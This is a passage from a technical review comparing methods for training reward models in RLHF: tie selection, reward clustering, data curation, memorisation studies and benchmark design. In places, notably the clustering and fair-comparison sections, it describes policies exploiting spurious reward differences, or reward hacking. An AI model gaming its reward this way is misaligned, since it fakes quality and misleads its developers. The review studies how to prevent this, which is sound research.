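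The penalty in s also applies to pairs that the reward model ranked wrongly before any rewriting, so DynaCF gives less weight to some of the hardest pairs, while RRM and Crome give such pairs more weight. DynaCF's gains are therefore unlikely to come from a focus on hard examples, although the researchers didn't test the penalty separately or train a policy with the reward.

### Choosing the most useful ties

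Instead of pairing two responses with an unrelated prompt, a developer can construct ties from responses that are equally good and differ only in a spurious attribute. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, study which of these ties to use. They work with DPO, where the policy's own probabilities define the reward. With each response as the winner half the time, the loss for a tie with reward gap m is

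−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

The loss on a tie has slope ½ tanh(m/2), where m is the gap between the two responses' scores. The slope is 0.05 at a gap of 0.2 and 0.45 at a gap of 3, so training on a tie changes the model very little if it already scores the two responses almost equally. Moya and colleagues select the ties with the largest gaps. Once the ties exist, this selection needs no extra gradient computations and no list of spurious attributes.

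They tested the method on data where spurious attributes favoured the wrong answer. In one task, a 1-billion-parameter language model recommends one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and some fixed noise determine which hotel is better. Seven other details, such as the building's age, are correlated with the better hotel in training and with the worse one in the test. Accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In a second task, which used emojis as the misleading attribute, accuracy was 68.4% and 59.3%, respectively.

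These results are strong for so few examples, but the researchers planted the attributes themselves, which let them build exact ties. With natural preference data, someone first has to produce pairs of equally good responses.

Moya and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that reliance on spurious attributes can persist even with unlimited data from the same distribution. Enough varied data would remove the reliance if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a reward that the policy can represent. If the policy can only approximate that reward, a spurious attribute may still help reduce the loss, however many preference pairs there are.

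### Merging scores that barely differ

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, change only how training uses the scores. They argue that reward models are oversensitive, giving different scores to equally good responses. For example, Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct answers to a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, but one released reward model scores them −1.3 and −19.3. It gives −18.8 to a player who won nothing there.

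Such differences matter in GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's spread. If four equally good responses score 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.1, the division makes training favour the last two as strongly as if the gap were much larger than 0.1.

The remedy scores each response four times while randomly switching off 2% of the network's units, to estimate the score's uncertainty. It then groups responses whose scores are probably within a set distance of each other and gives every response in a group the same whole-number reward. This slows training by about 15%.

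Viswanathan and colleagues trained policies with four released reward models and compared raw with clustered scores in 24 settings. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in ten settings and never worse by that margin. This test is lenient, however. In one setting, average accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 51.6% to 33.4% with clustering because one of the three runs collapsed, which made the variation between runs so large that the fall didn't count as a loss.

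Clustering can stop a policy from exploiting small spurious differences in reward. In a simulation, 20% of the training pairs rewarded vague wording such as "possibly". Policies trained on the raw reward used such wording more and more and became less accurate, while those trained on clustered rewards stayed accurate. But a reward model that overrates long responses by several points will still do so after clustering. Clustering also doesn't make the ranking depend more on the prompt.

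### Better data and written judgements

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, kept the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and concentrated on the data. People first verified a set of preference pairs, using search engines and running code where necessary. The researchers then trained a reward model on early labels and tested it against the human labels. For each mistake, they retrieved up to eight similar unverified pairs, which several language models labelled using human-labelled examples as a guide. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs. They used automatic checks to extend the collection to 40 million pairs and trained on 26 million of them.

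DynaCF's experiments used two of the same base models, which allows a rough comparison. All figures are percentages.

| Base model and training | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 83.2 | 63.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 85.5 | 66.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, Skywork-Reward-V2 data | 93.4 | 75.5 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 86.9 | 67.9 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 87.5 | 68.0 | 74.2 |
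| Qwen3-8B, Skywork-Reward-V2 data | 93.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 |

The better data adds 7 to 13 points over ordinary training on the smaller dataset, while DynaCF adds at most about 4. Other training settings differed too, and few developers can collect 26 million pairs. But overlap with the benchmarks is unlikely to explain the result, because the gain appears on RewardBench 2, whose prompts are mostly new. Liu and colleagues also compared released variants of an earlier 27-billion-parameter model. The variants with a modified loss all averaged below the original, though one was only 0.2 points lower. They caution that this may not apply to other models.

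Better data has not stopped reward models from neglecting the prompt. The 8B model in the last row ranked only 70% of style pairs correctly in Zhou and Li's benchmark, where a model that ignores the prompt would score 50%.

Many developers now use a language model as the judge instead. A generative reward model writes an assessment before it gives a score or picks a winner, and a rubric lists criteria for it to check. A rubric written for a particular prompt should make the judgement depend on that prompt, if the judge follows it. In the 2025 comparison by Liu and colleagues, the best generative model scored 83.9% on RM-Bench, just above their Qwen3-8B reward model at 82.6% but below their strongest 8B model. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, the language models used as judges scored 42% to 65%, while the Qwen3-8B reward model scored 73.4%.

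On RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was much better than the best ordinary reward model at mathematics (89.8% against 77.6%) but worse at Focus, where the wrong responses drift away from the request (80.5% against 98.4%). Much stronger language models have appeared since, so these figures probably understate what current judges can do. Qwen3-235B scored 69.8% on the style pairs, so a large general model doesn't automatically follow the prompt's preferences. That test used a direct ranking, so it doesn't measure how much a good rubric would help.

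### What reward models learn from preference data

Two studies of ordinary training help explain why changes to the data can matter so much. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut off the ends of the chosen and rejected responses and trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on what remained. The table gives the models' overall accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 25% |
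|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 80,000 pairs | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 55.6 |
| SHP (written by people) | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 67.1 |

Training on only the first half of each response lowers accuracy by less than a point at most, and with one dataset it raises accuracy a lot. The opening of a response evidently contains most of what these models learn to use. That could include legitimate signs of quality, such as whether the response addresses the request, as well as tone and formatting. Truncation also preserves relative length, because it removes the same proportion of both responses. With the Skywork data, accuracy in Reasoning rose from 70% to 81% when the models trained on only the first 40% of each response, which leaves out the end of most solutions. High accuracy in that category is therefore poor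 evidence that a reward model has learned to check final answers.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much reward models memorise individual preference pairs. They trained 25 reward models from Llama-3.2-1B on overlapping parts of a dataset, so that 20 models trained on each pair and five did not. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability that the 20 models give to the human choice, minus the average for the other five. If those averages are 90% and 30%, the score is 0.6.

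Verhoeven and colleagues used the two datasets with real annotators, PRISM and Community Alignment. In PRISM, where 21 language models wrote the responses, which model wrote a response best predicted the reward models' behaviour. The reward models learned to favour text from certain language models and memorised the cases where people had preferred a weaker model's response. In Community Alignment, the reward models memorised the choices of less educated users. Nearly all these users had joined in a second recruitment wave, and the researchers found no difference in their English or their topics that would explain the effect.

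On unseen pairs, the reward models relied on simple rules, such as favouring longer responses and those that comply with the request. They could predict exceptions, such as preferred refusals, mainly after training on them. They also memorised pairs in which people strongly preferred one response, although a model should ideally learn general rules from such clear cases and memorise only the difficult ones. The training loss may partly explain this in PRISM, because it took the strength of each preference into account, but the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment.

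These results are associations, and each estimate for unseen pairs rests on only five models. Still, they show a limit of methods that remove named attributes, since few developers would think to list "sounds like a particular language model" or "comes from the second recruitment wave". A prompt-free gap could in principle detect the first attribute, because a writer's style is visible under any prompt. It would miss the second to the extent that the recruitment wave shows in what users ask. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend benchmarks that hold out whole groups of users or response models, which would expose reliance on either attribute.

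### What benchmark scores can and cannot show

The best reward models score about 95% on RewardBench, which leaves little room to distinguish between good ones. Liu and colleagues, the Skywork team, compared 31 open models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80% to over 90% did not reliably improve results on seven newer benchmarks. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models, RewardBench scores correlate negatively with the performance of policies trained using those models.

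On RewardBench 2, the best model in Malik and colleagues' 2025 comparison had an average score of 84.1%, and Viswanathan and colleagues still gave 84% as the top score in June 2026. Scores differ widely between two categories that depend on the prompt. The best model scores 98.4% in Focus, which tests whether it can detect off-topic responses, but 66.3% in Precise Instruction Following, which tests whether it can check that a response meets an exact requirement, such as not using the letter u. A gain in the average could come from either of these categories or from others.

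On RM-Bench, the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard pairs measures how much a reward model favours elaborate style. DynaCF reduced this gap from 50 to 41 points for Qwen3-4B. But its prompts don't ask for a particular style, so a reward model that ignored style completely would do very well on RM-Bench, even though it would fail to reward a table when a user asked for one.

None of these benchmarks tests reward models against a policy that learns to exploit their errors, so their scores can be misleading. For example, clustering rewards lowered the scores of all four reward models in the Ties category of RewardBench 2, in one case from 80.2% to 69.8%, although training with clustered rewards usually gave equal or better policies.

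### What a fair comparison needs

Published comparisons do not yet show whether splitting the reward works better than simpler remedies. Mao and colleagues' selection method beat RRM on RewardBench, while CARP beat RRM with only one of two base models. RRM beat ODIN on AlpacaEval in the RRM paper's own experiments. The newer method usually wins in the paper that introduces it, perhaps partly because its developers tune it more carefully than the baselines.

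Independent teams have replicated RRM's gains. It improved on ordinary single-score reward models by 3 to 5 points in Mao and colleagues' tests, by about 3 in Lu and colleagues' and by 1 to 6 in Srivastava and colleagues'. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), whose method trains on responses designed to fool the reward model, also describes RRM's approach as effective. Other teams' results for InfoRM are less consistent. Duan and colleagues measured gains of 3 to 7 points on RewardBench, while Yang and colleagues found it no better than ordinary training on most of their preference data.

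A fair test would give every method the same base model, preference pairs and amount of tuning, because baselines differ between papers. Qi and colleagues trained an ordinary 2-billion-parameter model on SHP, and it scored 70.1% on RewardBench. Mao and colleagues reported only 63% for an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model trained on SHP, and 72% with selection by d. The two teams may have used different parts of SHP or weighted the categories differently. But if better training settings could raise the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model to 70%, most of the reported gain would disappear. Malik and colleagues found that the choice of checkpoint within a model family affects a reward model's abilities, and that training for more than one pass can help, contrary to common advice.

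The test should also include a control for hard examples. RRM and Crome keep artificial pairs that an ordinary model gets wrong, the Skywork pipeline searches for data similar to its reward model's mistakes, and selection by d favours pairs in which the model generally prefers the rejected response. Any of these might work mainly because training on difficult pairs is more useful. Comparing each method with training on an equal number of original pairs with the smallest total gap would show how much of its benefit remains after accounting for difficulty.

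A test of whether the reward depends on the prompt needs to include the same responses under prompts that call for opposite rankings. A policy should also be trained against each reward, for long enough that a policy trained against an ordinary reward model starts reward hacking, and a separate judge should assess quality. Malik and colleagues' PPO results suggest that the reward model and policy should start from the same model family, since a mismatch can hide differences between rewards.

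The table shows which kinds of generalisation the main experiments tested. "Both changed" means a benchmark with new prompts and responses from other sources. A dash means the main experiments didn't test this.

| Method | New prompts, same responses | Altered responses | Both changed | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by d | – | – | RewardBench | DPO, best of 32 |
| ODIN | – | – | – | PPO |
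| InfoRM (Miao and colleagues) | – | – | RewardBench, RM-Bench | PPO |
| DIR (Li and colleagues) | – | Added phrase | RewardBench, RM-Bench | PPO |
| CARP | – | Rewritten responses | RewardBench | Best of 8 |
| CausalRM | – | Added phrase, changed answers | Other preference datasets | PPO |
| BNRM | – | – | RewardBench, RM-Bench | PPO |
| RRM | – | Added phrase | RewardBench | DPO, best of 64 |
| Crome | – | Reworded text | RewardBench | Best of 32 |
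| DynaCF | – | Edited style | RewardBench 1 and 2, RM-Bench | – |
| Selective ties | – | Reversed attributes | – | – |
| Clustered rewards | – | – | RewardBench 2 (Ties) | GRPO |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Styled responses | – | Seven benchmarks | Best of N |

The first column covers the most direct test of the failure that motivates splitting reward into prompt-free and prompt-related parts, but it has only one entry. That entry comes from Zhou and Li's benchmark and is for a model trained with the ordinary loss. Running the benchmark on models trained with the ordinary loss, RRM, selection by total gap and selection by d would require only scoring existing texts. If selection by d makes a reward model use the prompt more, it should improve the benchmark score more than selection by total gap does.
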